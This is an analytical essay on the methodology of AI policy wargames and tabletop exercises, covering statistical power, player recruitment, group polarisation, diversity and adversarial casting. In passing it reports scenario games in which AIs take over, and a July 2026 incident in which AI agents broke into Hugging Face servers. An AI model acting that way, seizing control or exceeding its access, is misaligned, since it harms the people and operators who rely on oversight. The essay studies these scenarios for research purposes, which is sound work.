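RAND's ten runs of the Viral Uplift scenario had 119 participants, an average of 11.9 per run. No one has published a value of ρ for an AI exercise, so the table uses several possible values.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
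| 0 | 1.0 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 28 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 10 |

If 60% of 119 participants wanted better early warning of outbreaks and their answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. If answers within a run were correlated, with ρ at 0.3, the margin would be about 18 points, and the true figure among similar people could be anywhere from 42% to 78%. When the whole table makes a decision together, such as whether to recommend closing the borders, each run gives only one answer, so ten runs give ten observations however many people attended.

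Comparisons between experts and novices are weakest when each group plays in separate runs. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario had one run with only officials and three that included analysts. Testing whether a table of officials plays differently therefore means comparing one run with three, even though the runs had fifty places in total.

Mixing experts and novices in each run would remove some of the noise caused by differences between runs, because both groups would have the same facilitator, dice rolls and outspoken participants. But the novices could then copy the experts. If a former deputy secretary speaks first and three students agree with her, the notes will show no difference between experts and students. Organisers can avoid this by asking for written answers before anyone speaks. The correlation between answers from players in the same run (ρ) should then be close to zero, unless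 the players already know each other or have been reading the same things.

### A comparison that would measure the effect

An organiser with patience and a large mailing list could find out whether expertise changes what an AI company does in a game. She would vary only the person who plays its chief executive:

1. Recruit three groups of people for that role: engineers from AI companies, mid-level officials, and people of similar age and education who work on neither AI nor policy. Record what each of them believes about AI beforehand, since engineers and officials may differ in their beliefs as well as in their knowledge.
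2. Give everyone the same two-page briefing. Before any discussion, each person writes down alone whether the company should deploy its new system, and what other options it has.
3. Draw lots to decide which group supplies the chief executive in each run. Fill the other roles from one common pool, and don't tell those players what the chief executive does for a living.
4. Use two scenarios with turns written in advance, each played equally often with all three groups. Rotate the facilitators too, so that none of them works mainly with engineers.
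5. Have people who don't know the players' backgrounds read the transcripts. They record the decision and count the different options that came up, and a separate panel judges how many of those would be workable.

The second step measures how people differ before they play, and the later steps measure how much of that difference remains after two hours with other players. Both are necessary because the drug company experiments suggest that differences between individuals could vanish in a group. The count of options matters because expertise may affect it even if all three groups deploy equally often.

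Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum studied nuclear escalation by running many rounds of SIGNAL, an online game in which three players lead imaginary countries. To test the effect of the weapons, they varied which ones were available and kept the rest of the game the same. The same approach would work for comparing different kinds of players, although an online game loses much of the conversation that an exercise like RAND's is meant to produce.

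The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose one group of chief executives would deploy half the time and another 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs about 39 runs for each group, or 117 for all three. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, so at least one organisation could manage this. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many runs.

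Changing one seat at a time requires a manageable number of experts. Over 39 runs, filling one seat with an engineer takes 39 engineers, while filling all twelve seats takes 468. But the result would apply only to that seat. It wouldn't show what happens when everyone at the table is an expert, which is closer to what an AI company's own exercise looks like.

Organisers probably won't be able to test the effect of rank, since they are unlikely to persuade 39 cabinet members to play the same scenario with strangers. The written question in the second step may be the most they can get from people at that level. A former minister could answer it in about ten minutes.

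## What happens when the players share a worldview

Players with very different knowledge can still share a worldview. An engineer, a civil servant and a student might all expect AI to overtake human researchers within a few years, and fear that this could end badly. Mixing professions then adds knowledge to the exercise but no disagreement on those points. The players may well be right. But if they assume a race between AI companies and act one out, the organisers would be wrong to report as a finding that AI leads to races.

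### From recruitment to the debrief

Recruitment is the best-documented way a run can end up with players who nearly all share a belief, such as that American and Chinese companies will race. Word of mouth brought Intelligence Rising groups that already cared about AI risk. But people who share an interest in a subject can still disagree about it. Organisers seldom ask players beforehand what they believe, so we can only infer that players thought alike from the fact that they came from the same circles.

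There is some direct evidence that players' beliefs about what AI could do also limit a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to dominate everyone else. The players may have understood markets well, or they may have had trouble imagining something so unfamiliar, although the East India Company once came fairly close to such dominance.

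The designers also built their own beliefs into the game. They made AI advance faster than their median estimates, partly to leave players thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. To the designers' chagrin, the faster timeline proved surprisingly accurate. A group that expected rapid progress in 2020 therefore started with a better assumption about its pace than a more representative group would have. A player who doubted that progress would be rapid would have been wrong about the technology, but could still have shown how a minister with the same doubts would behave.

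Shared beliefs probably also determine which moves seem reasonable. Players in Intelligence Rising seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force, and they used cyberattacks widely for espionage. Beyond this example, the claim is mostly inference, because the notes can't record a move that nobody thinks of. If everyone takes the race for granted, for example, perhaps nobody will play an investor who loses patience and stops paying for the next model.

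The facilitator then has to accept or reject the moves. In the early, unstructured games, Avin and colleagues found that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which they tried to improve by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy. In one of these games, three players led the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator decided how technology progressed. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public living on social benefits such as a universal basic income, and reports that someone had built AGI. Sources in the game put confidence in its safety at anywhere from 25% to 75%. A facilitator who doubted that AGI was possible would have described a different outcome.

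Later versions have more rules, but facilitators still differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their rulings weren't independent. Nobody has shown that players accept a ruling because they share the facilitator's beliefs.

An organiser could test how much the rulings matter by keeping the players' moves fixed. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a test bed that does this for AI systems acting as adjudicators. The test bed uses an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles submit scripted moves over six turns, so no player can react to a ruling. The same method would work with human facilitators. One who expects AGI by 2030 and one who doesn't could rule on identical moves, and any difference between the two resulting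 histories would come from the facilitators.

Finally, the group has to make sense of the ending. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's finding that readers tended to reject any prediction that didn't match their own. Players might do the same in a debrief, treating the ending they expected as a lesson and any other as a fault in the game. This is plausible but unmeasured, and there is some evidence against it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players arrive fairly confident about how AI would develop and leave with more respect for the uncertainty, though this is the facilitators' impression from talking to players during and just after games, and a survey might not confirm it.

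### The chance of getting a doubter

How likely is a run to include even one person who doubts that AI will advance rapidly? Suppose a fraction p of the player pool are doubters, and the organisers draw n players independently. Each player has a probability of 1 − p of not being a doubter, so the probability that all n of them believe in rapid progress is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one doubter is therefore

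1 − (1 − p)^n

One doubter among twelve players may decide to keep quiet, so the table also gives the chance of at least two.

| Doubters in the pool | At least one among 12 players | At least two among 12 players |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 12% |
| 10% | 72% | 34% |
| 20% | 93% | 73% |
| 30% | 99% | 91% |

When doubters make up 30% of the pool, an organiser can rely on chance to include one. If they make up 5%, more than half of all runs will have none, and the organiser would need 59 players for a 95% chance of including at least one.

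Recruiting through friends makes this worse, because the draws are no longer independent. If the first player believes in rapid progress, the colleague she recommends probably does too. Suppose the pool is made up of four equally large circles of friends. Nobody in three of the circles doubts rapid progress, but 20% of the fourth do, so doubters still make up 5% of the pool. If the organisers pick one circle at random and recruit all twelve players from it, they have a one in four chance of picking the circle with doubters, and then a 93% chance of recruiting at least one, as in the table. The overall chance is therefore 23%, half of what independent draws would give.

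In the extreme case, each circle is unanimous, and the chance that a run includes a doubter falls to 5% however many players the organisers invite. The average number of doubters per run is 0.6 in all of these cases, but recruiting through friends concentrates them in fewer runs. An organiser who counts doubters across twenty runs may therefore think the mix is reasonable, even though most runs had none.

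### Do like-minded groups become more extreme?

The session could also strengthen the beliefs that the players share. Psychologists use the term group polarisation when people who lean one way before a discussion lean further that way after it. In a like-minded group, people hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, including some that are new to them. They also want the others to think well of them, so they may move towards the view the group seems to value.

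Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, describe the best-known experiment on political opinions. In it, 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. People from Boulder, a predominantly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, while people from Colorado Springs, which is predominantly conservative, became more conservative. Since the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, it is hard to attribute the change to an argument that would persuade anyone who heard it.

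*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that opinions within the groups also became more alike and more extreme, even when people gave them anonymously. This suggests that people weren't just pretending to agree in front of others. If AI exercises work the same way, organisers would have to ask players for their views beforehand, because anonymous questionnaires after the debrief won't recover what they thought when they arrived.

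The experiment has clear limits. If each group had about six people, the 63 participants formed only ten or eleven groups, and members of the same group aren't independent observations. Every group was like-minded, so the results can't show how far the same people would have moved in mixed groups. The issues were also ones on which liberals and conservatives already define themselves against each other. AI safety researchers may be less attached to their guesses about what a Chinese ministry would do, though some are probably very attached to their views on whether to slow AI down.

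Other experiments have found much less polarisation. *Talking with like-minded people*, by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, uses data from a 2012 Finnish experiment in which 207 people discussed immigration. The researchers scored attitudes from 0, the most restrictive, to 14, the most permissive, and assigned people at random to like-minded or mixed groups. In like-minded groups, the average score of restrictive people rose from 5.05 to about 5.7 by the end of the day, and to 6.15 three weeks later, whereas polarisation would have lowered it. In mixed groups, restrictive people moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Only the like-minded groups of permissive people became slightly more extreme.

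Part of this change may not have come from the discussions. Restrictive people in a control group, who only filled in questionnaires, also became more permissive, by 0.49 points. The restrictive like-minded groups moved only 0.67 points on the day, so talking may have added little. But the discussions didn't make them more extreme. One likely reason is that everyone began with the same balanced briefing on the facts, and trained moderators made sure people justified their opinions and nobody dominated.

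People also became more moderate when real money was at stake. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 participants divided money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Groups were either like-minded or mixed, and decided either unanimously or by the median. Discussion consistently moved decisions towards benchmarks of fairness.

The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public receive briefing materials and discuss policy in moderated groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, examined 21 of them, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They put attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarisation as

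P = (mean after − mean before) × S

where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. Suppose a group's average support for pausing AI development rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Then P is 0.1, and the group has polarised. If support falls to 0.6, P is −0.1, and the group has become more moderate. Luskin and colleagues found no routine or strong polarisation, and what pattern there was pointed faintly towards moderation. These groups were usually not like-minded to begin with, though, so the finding says more about moderated discussion than about groups of friends.

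An AI exercise falls between Colorado and Finland. It has a facilitator and a written briefing, but the briefing usually describes one future in which AI advances quickly, without giving the arguments for and against expecting it. Roles may help during play, because they give people a reason to argue for things they don't believe. Avin and colleagues cite work by Duke and Geurts suggesting that role-play can reduce groupthink in politics. The debrief is more like Colorado, since players speak as themselves and nobody has to argue the other side. Organisers could find out which case their exercise more closely resembles by asking players the same few questions before the briefing, after the last turn and after the debrief, and calculating P for each stage.

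### Safety champions and the decision to deploy

If players' beliefs largely determine results, players who worry about AI should play cautiously. Intelligence Rising is a good test because its facilitators describe both what players said about safety and what they did.

In almost every game, at least one actor championed AI safety, though sometimes only from the middle of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. If only 30% of players were inclined to speak up for safety, the sampling formula gives a 97% chance that a ten-player game would include at least one of them. We would therefore expect a champion in almost every game with this pool of players, so the pattern is weak evidence that a real government or company would champion safety.

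The champions did have some success. In some games, players paused development before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services (a collection of AI systems that would be about as transformative as AGI). The pause gave them time to check that the technology was safe, and the facilitators write that such caution often prevented a catastrophe.

Players worried about safety sometimes agreed to stop early, but a team with the most advanced AI within reach faced a separate decision about whether to deploy it. No team ever chose to delay deployment over imminent safety concerns, and the companies cut corners on safety in the endgame, even though the players representing them had often spent much of the game persuading governments to take the risks seriously.

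The facilitators describe the pauses as "perhaps less realistic" but don't say the same of the deployments. They may be right, since companies under pressure tend to keep going. But a reader who already expects a race will see the deployments as a finding and the pauses as a result of players being too nice. Someone who expects governments to step in could draw the opposite conclusion from the same 43 games.

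### Nineteen animal advocates in Warsaw

Another community, the animal movement, ran into trouble with its own methods. In September 2025, 19 of its leaders met in Warsaw for a three-hour, four-round exercise about AGI and animal welfare, which the organisers had adapted from the *AI 2027* exercise. The organisers assigned roles by expertise, and the players acted as governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders, journalists and animal advocates.

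The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing AI-managed farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Advocates ran large campaigns against the Chinese farms in several parts of Africa, but consumers cared more about cheap and plentiful chicken. An attempted undercover investigation in China failed. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until AGI made them replaceable, and the US government then ordered the company to fire them. As the risk of war grew, governments focused on food supplies and gave little attention to animal welfare. The game ended with the United States and China close to a world war.

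This counts against the simple worry that a group of believers will see its beliefs confirmed. The players had built careers on campaigns and public pressure, and they watched both fail, even though they could have had the campaigns succeed. One said afterwards that the animal groups had been woefully unprepared, and another concluded that time was running out to influence the future for animals.

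But animal advocates also played the governments and the meat producers. Activists who spend their careers facing hostile officials may play officials as hostile, so the failures could reflect what the movement expects from its opponents. The format also put slow methods at a disadvantage, because a campaign that needs five years to change a law can't do much when AGI arrives after the second round. An earlier run of the animal scenario had ended in much the same way, with war approaching. That could mean that great-power conflict would crowd out animal welfare, or that a game derived from a forecast about a race with China tends to end in conflict with China. The organisers warned against treating the outcome as a prediction, and said they would require more of the players' moves to be about animals next time.

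### Roles, incentives or expectations?

One explanation for why players who feared advanced AI deployed it anyway is that their roles overrode their beliefs. The best evidence is that the teams playing AI companies behaved less responsibly than those playing either government, especially in the endgame. All the teams came from the same pool of players, so a general lack of concern about safety can't explain the difference. Players may have got caught up in the company's interests, as people in the lawsuit experiments did with their side of the case, or they may have followed the instruction to act as their character would.

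Another explanation is that the game rewarded deployment, since the most advanced AI often arrived only on the final turn. If several teams had it, each rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system meant a bad ending for everyone. If two teams each have a system with a 70% chance of being safe and both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 49% (0.7 × 0.7). If only one team deploys, the chance of a safe outcome is 70%. Waiting would therefore have made humanity much safer, but the team that waited would have let its rival win. This incentive affects only players who want to win or who fear what the rival would do with the technology.

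*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied incentives like these with people recruited online. The main analysis included 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner or a player who tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

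A simplified calculation for the 60% version shows how the choice depends on the rival. It leaves out the small payments in each round and assumes that both players make the same choice throughout.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You always Safe | 50 | 0 |
| You always Unsafe | 40 | 20 |

The numbers are your expected points. You score more by matching your rival, whether they are careful or reckless. But with a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does.

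The participants behaved roughly as this suggests. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead. Participants' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't significantly predict what they did. If the same holds for AI exercises, selecting cautious people to play the companies may not make the companies act cautiously.

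However, the study set out to test other hypotheses, which failed, and its main findings come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards. The rival's influence also looks less certain in the statistical model they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the effect is less than half as large and just misses significance. Finally, players in the experiment were risking their own earnings, and someone willing to risk 100 points might not be willing to risk humanity.

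The remaining explanation is that players acted out a race because they expected one. It fits this group, because a player who is sure that a rival will be reckless has good reason to be reckless too. If all the players have read the same warnings about AI races, each may expect the others to deploy and so deploy as well, confirming what the others expected. Shared concern about safety would not prevent this and might encourage it, since a safety-minded team can tell itself that the technology is better in its hands than in a rival's.

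In an early online game of Intelligence Rising, the United States led negotiations for an agreement to stop most research on more capable AI. The player for Alphabet, Google's parent company, broke the agreement and tried to build AGI, reasoning that if anyone was going to build it, it should be the company that had done the most safety research. One of the two people playing the United States later regretted having agreed to overlook some of Alphabet's forbidden research. This player had realised that a rival's victory was better than everyone losing, but thought that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. The player also wondered whether they had been imitating a real administration or playing an altruist who had slipped into the government, and concluded that they had alternated between the two.

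One game offers some support for all of these explanations. Across the 43 games, the incentives were probably the main reason no team delayed. The clients ranged from insurers to student groups, and at least a few teams would probably have waited if personal beliefs had been decisive. These groups all played under the same rules, but they may also have shared the expectation that companies race, so the games can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of that expectation.

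Organisers could test whether players deploy because of the game's incentives or because of their shared beliefs about companies. They could run the game again with similar players and change only the incentives, adding two turns after the first chance to deploy and giving a team that waits a real prospect of winning later. If these players wait, the original incentives led the earlier players to deploy. Organisers could also ask each player in writing, before the first turn, what they would do if they ran the company and what they think its real chief executive would do. Players who say that they would wait but the executive would deploy, and who then deploy, are acting out their beliefs about how companies behave. Those beliefs may be accurate, but the game would not have tested them.

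### What a shared outlook makes possible

Some agreement is useful because it saves time. In a two-hour exercise, a twenty-minute argument about whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers takes up a sixth of the session. If everyone knows the basics, and knows that the others know them too, players can skip that argument and start on harder problems, as the better-informed groups in Intelligence Rising did.

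Like-minded groups can also make it easier to speak. Himmelroos and colleagues point out that such groups can be protected spaces for people who find political disagreement hard to face. A junior official who privately worries about losing control of AI may say so only if she doesn't expect the others to laugh. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that playing the game made it normal to talk about drastic change from AI, which might otherwise seem too speculative for a professional meeting.

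For some questions, the organisers need every player to accept the premise. When a ministry wants to know what it would lack if AGI arrived in 2028, a player who spends the session arguing that AGI won't arrive before 2050 doesn't help answer that question. The result is then conditional, and the report should make this clear, for example by stating that these players thought the ministry would need its own technical staff if AGI arrived in 2028. The result is misleading only if someone later cites it as evidence that AGI is coming in 2028.

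A shared outlook is useful mostly because the players share knowledge, such as what a safety test measures or how someone might steal a model. Players can share this knowledge and still disagree about how fast AI will advance, whether China would keep an agreement, or whether a company would ever wait. A short reading list can supply it before the session. The list should include some writers who disagree with one another, or the players will all arrive with the same forecast too.

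## Mixed groups and players cast to oppose

Players may not argue the case of opposing writers just because those writers are on the reading list, so an organiser who wants disagreement during play can recruit players who differ from one another. She can also use adversarial casting, which means casting someone to oppose the other players' plans or assumptions, or someone who really does oppose them.

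### Five kinds of difference

Organisers often want a diverse group without saying how its members should differ. In its guide to scenario workshops, for example, CISA (2023) tells the coordinator to maximise the diversity of backgrounds in each group. At least five kinds of difference matter in an AI exercise.

| Difference | What it could add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | Moves and procedures that others don't know | An insurer knows when a company would lose its cover for releasing a risky system |
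| Nationality | Another government's fears and limits | A Dutch official knows what it costs her country to restrict exports of chipmaking machines |
| Politics | What a party and its voters would accept | A former Republican staffer knows which AI laws her old boss would block |
| Demographics | Different experience of who gets hurt | A 24-year-old may see mass automation differently from someone about to retire |
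| Beliefs about AI | Different expectations of what happens next | Someone who expects slow progress may refuse to pay for emergency measures |

These examples are illustrations, and no AI exercise seems to have varied these differences one at a time. Organisers can't include every combination, because five differences with only two varieties each would produce 32, and most exercises have about a dozen seats. They have to choose the mix to suit the purpose of the exercise. A session on whether Washington and Beijing could agree to pause AI development needs people who disagree about whether the other side would keep its word. A session on missing emergency powers would benefit more from a lawyer, an engineer and someone who runs a power grid.

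### Hong and Page's theorem

Many arguments for mixed groups cite a mathematical result that Hong and Page (2004) published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either the 20 highest scorers or 20 people at random. The paper sets out conditions under which the random 20 do better.

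Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity (differences in demographics, culture and training) from functional diversity (differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions). Their result concerns only functional diversity. In their model, a problem-solver is a search rule that moves to better solutions until it can't find one. Another solver then continues from that point, so a team stops only at a solution that no member can improve.

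Suppose each of four people has a 1 in 3 chance of getting stuck on a plan, unable to improve it. The chance that all four get stuck is 1 in 81 if they get stuck independently, but 1 in 3 if they all think alike. Hong and Page argue that the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

They tested this in a simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each worth a random amount between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that far ahead and moved whenever it found a higher value. With steps of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. In one trial, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. Over 50 trials, teams of ten random solvers reached 94.5, and teams of the ten best reached 92.6. With teams of twenty, the gap shrank to less than one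 point.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Wherever a solver starts, it ends at a solution that is at least as good.
2. No solver always finds the best solution.
3. For every solution except the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement.
4. One solver has the highest average performance, with no ties.

It then states that, with probability one, there are a number N₁ and a larger number N such that a group of N₁ solvers drawn at random outperforms a group of the N₁ best individuals from a separate random draw of N.

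In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Her example has six solvers, each represented by one face of a die. Throwing the die 50 times produces a random team of 50 that has about a 99.9% chance of including all six. Throwing it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 almost certainly produces 50 copies of the single best solver, and in this model copies achieve no more than one solver alone. The random team wins because it includes all six solvers, and the theorem's assumptions already imply that all six together always succeed.

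Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but finds that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The result also depends on solutions being given random values. If neighbouring solutions have similar values, as they often do in real problems, teams of the best performers can do better.

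Thompson seems right about the theorem. The simpler idea that people who think alike overlook the same things doesn't depend on it, but isn't enough for an organiser to choose players for a role-play. Solvers in the model all want the same thing and recognise an improvement immediately. In an exercise, however, the player for Europe may welcome a pause that is a defeat for the player running an AI company, and the facilitator decides whether a plan worked.

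The third assumption is the one organisers most need to check. If nobody in the player pool has worked in a Chinese ministry, there may be nobody who can correct a plan that such a person would know is hopeless. Drawing names at random is also a poor way to fill a dozen seats, because with six equally common kinds of player, a random twelve would include all six only 44% of the time.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

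Organisers who can't find a sceptic sometimes ask a believer to argue like one. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested how well this works and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each chose one of eight bands of compensation, and everyone chose less than $150,000. Two of the other members appeared to agree with them, and in some groups the third did too. In other groups, the third member argued for a high award, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The computer supplied all the messages, so her arguments were the same in both cases.

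Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had more thoughts of their own, and they weighed both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether it helps if others know what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with one member an accomplice of the experimenters who typed from a script. She was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown to the others, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

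The sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference, even when she was known to believe what she argued. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

The "sincere" dissenter was an accomplice too, so the effect came from what the group believed about her. The experiment also counted and rated solutions from people who were typing to each other, a very different task from a cabinet deciding whether to shut down data centres. It compared kinds of dissenter with one another, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no opposition at all. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found some benefit from the technique when they compared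 it with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a rival proposal, in 25 groups working on a planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

Nemeth's results pose a problem for role-play, because everyone is playing a part. Suppose a player cast as secretary of war really doubts that AI agents can copy themselves to other computers. If she says so in role, the others may think she is playing a stubborn secretary and look for a way around her. Before the briefing, the facilitator could ask her to tell the group, speaking as herself, what she doubts and why.

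In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. A single challenger may be enough to free others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

### Van Riper and the sunken fleet

A player cast as an enemy can attack a plan as well as argue against it. In the summer of 2002, the US military tested a concept called rapid decisive operations in an exercise named Millennium Challenge. The exercise cost $250 million. More than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran it. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, Red. The National Security Archive (2024) recounts that he attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American battle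 group in ten minutes.

The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), lists the limits on what he could do:

- Red could not begin significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The organisers changed the night rules twice, and the last version let the Americans start a fight but not Red.
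- Red could not disrupt the American deployment before play began, although mining the sea and attacking from merchant ships were central to its strategy.
- The control group ruled that Red had destroyed four American ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer had judged the losses to be much heavier. Van Riper says the ruling reflected how many ships the Americans needed to continue.
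- From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff. After that, Van Riper writes, the Americans no longer faced a thinking enemy commander.

Van Riper was judging the treatment of his own side, but he rated how much each problem would affect the test and called several minor, including fictional news reports that favoured the Americans.

General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave the organisers' side at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He saw the event as an experiment on new concepts, and it had to reach certain stages to produce any data. It also involved real troops and aircraft, and the organisers had the C-17 transport planes for only 36 hours. If Red had spread persistent chemicals over the landing area, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere. The organisers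 could do neither, so they barred Red from using such chemicals.

Kernan also explained why the fleet was so exposed. The real ships had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the simulation moved their computer versions there too, within sight of the shore. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they had been firing at commercial traffic.

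General Peter Pace argued for the restart in remarks quoted in *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). He said that if an opponent kills you on the first day, you can sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and get 13 more days of experiment.

Pace's argument justifies refloating the fleet, but not taking command away from Van Riper afterwards. Van Riper's early victory was weaker evidence than it looks, because the American ships were in the wrong place with some of their defences off. The later American victory was even weaker evidence because, as the command conceded in its own report, the organisers had constrained Red until the ending was scripted and an American win was assured.

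A tabletop exercise doesn't tie up transport planes that have to be returned, so it is easy to restart unless the players are officials with only two hours. Suppose the player for a Chinese company steals the leading American model in the first turn and ends the race that the organisers wanted to study. The organisers can record the theft as the result of that run, fix whatever made it too easy and start again, leaving the opponent free to try something else. They should agree to do this beforehand, because a facilitator whose scenario has just collapsed will be tempted to rule that the theft failed.

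A free opponent also requires secrecy between players. Van Riper had no access to American data, and the ambassador who played Van Riper's head of government hid his intentions even from Van Riper. Such secrecy is hard to reproduce around one conference table. In an exercise like RAND's, an opponent could not change what happens anyway, because staff write the next turn in advance.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

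Organisers can also create opposition by specifying one role's disposition. Two AI Futures Project games that Thomas Kwa took part in illustrate the effect.

In the game similar to a scenario called Plan A, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it also considered American dominance in AI unacceptable. The players for the AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China could not secure a pause, and the AIs won easily.

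Kwa's explanation is bargaining power. In the first game, the United States had more computing power and could probably have won the race if talks failed, though at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't even get Brazil, an economic partner, to back its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans. In the second game, China was ahead on safety and put everything into closing the gap in computing power. But the American government and a leading company didn't care about the risk of takeover, so China had nothing to offer them.

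These games show that, in the world the players imagined, a pause is possible if a cautious government is in the stronger position. They don't show how much its caution contributed, because the two games differed in which country was cautious, how strong it was, what it wanted besides safety, and how the players handled their roles. The AIs' goals were also drawn at random from a mix of safe and dangerous ones, so luck could have made the second game harder.

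With one run of each version, the outcomes could easily differ by chance. If both games had a 50% chance of ending in a pause, there would be a 25% chance of seeing a pause in the first and none in the second. Even if every later game repeated this pattern, the organisers would need four runs of each version to pass the usual 5% significance test. With three runs of each, chance alone would put all three pauses in the same version one time in ten.

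More runs of the same two games would still compare a cautious America with a cautious China. To learn how caution affects the outcome, the organisers would have to run the American game again with the same starting position but an ordinary American government, and assign players to the two versions at random. Until then, the reasons the players gave may be more useful than the results. Someone who knows Brazilian foreign policy could judge, for example, whether Brazil would be afraid to back a Chinese proposal.

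It is also easier to tell players to be cautious than to make them competent. The game began about nine months before superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, thought afterwards that China could have played more aggressively, and he wanted to try again with a China that pushed for a deal earlier. If he is right, "Optimal China" was only as competent as the people playing it, and a better negotiator might have changed the ending.

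### Who plays the president's side?

In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center held five exercises about an authoritarian president. It recruited players who differed politically instead of assigning them political differences. The 175 players represented cabinet secretaries, the military, Congress, the courts, state governments and the news media. Two exercises took place on Zoom and three in person, according to a co-leader's account in The Bulwark.

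Participants in a politically mixed exercise may still be asked to play a side they oppose. In *America's Dark Future*, Galen, a former Republican strategist and fierce critic of Donald Trump, writes that the organisers asked him to play one of the "ideological freaks" on the Red Team, which represented Trump's side. He probably knows how Republican officials work, but a player who thinks of his characters as freaks may make them more extreme than the real officials are. The same applies to veterans of the first Trump administration, some of whom left as opponents of the president.

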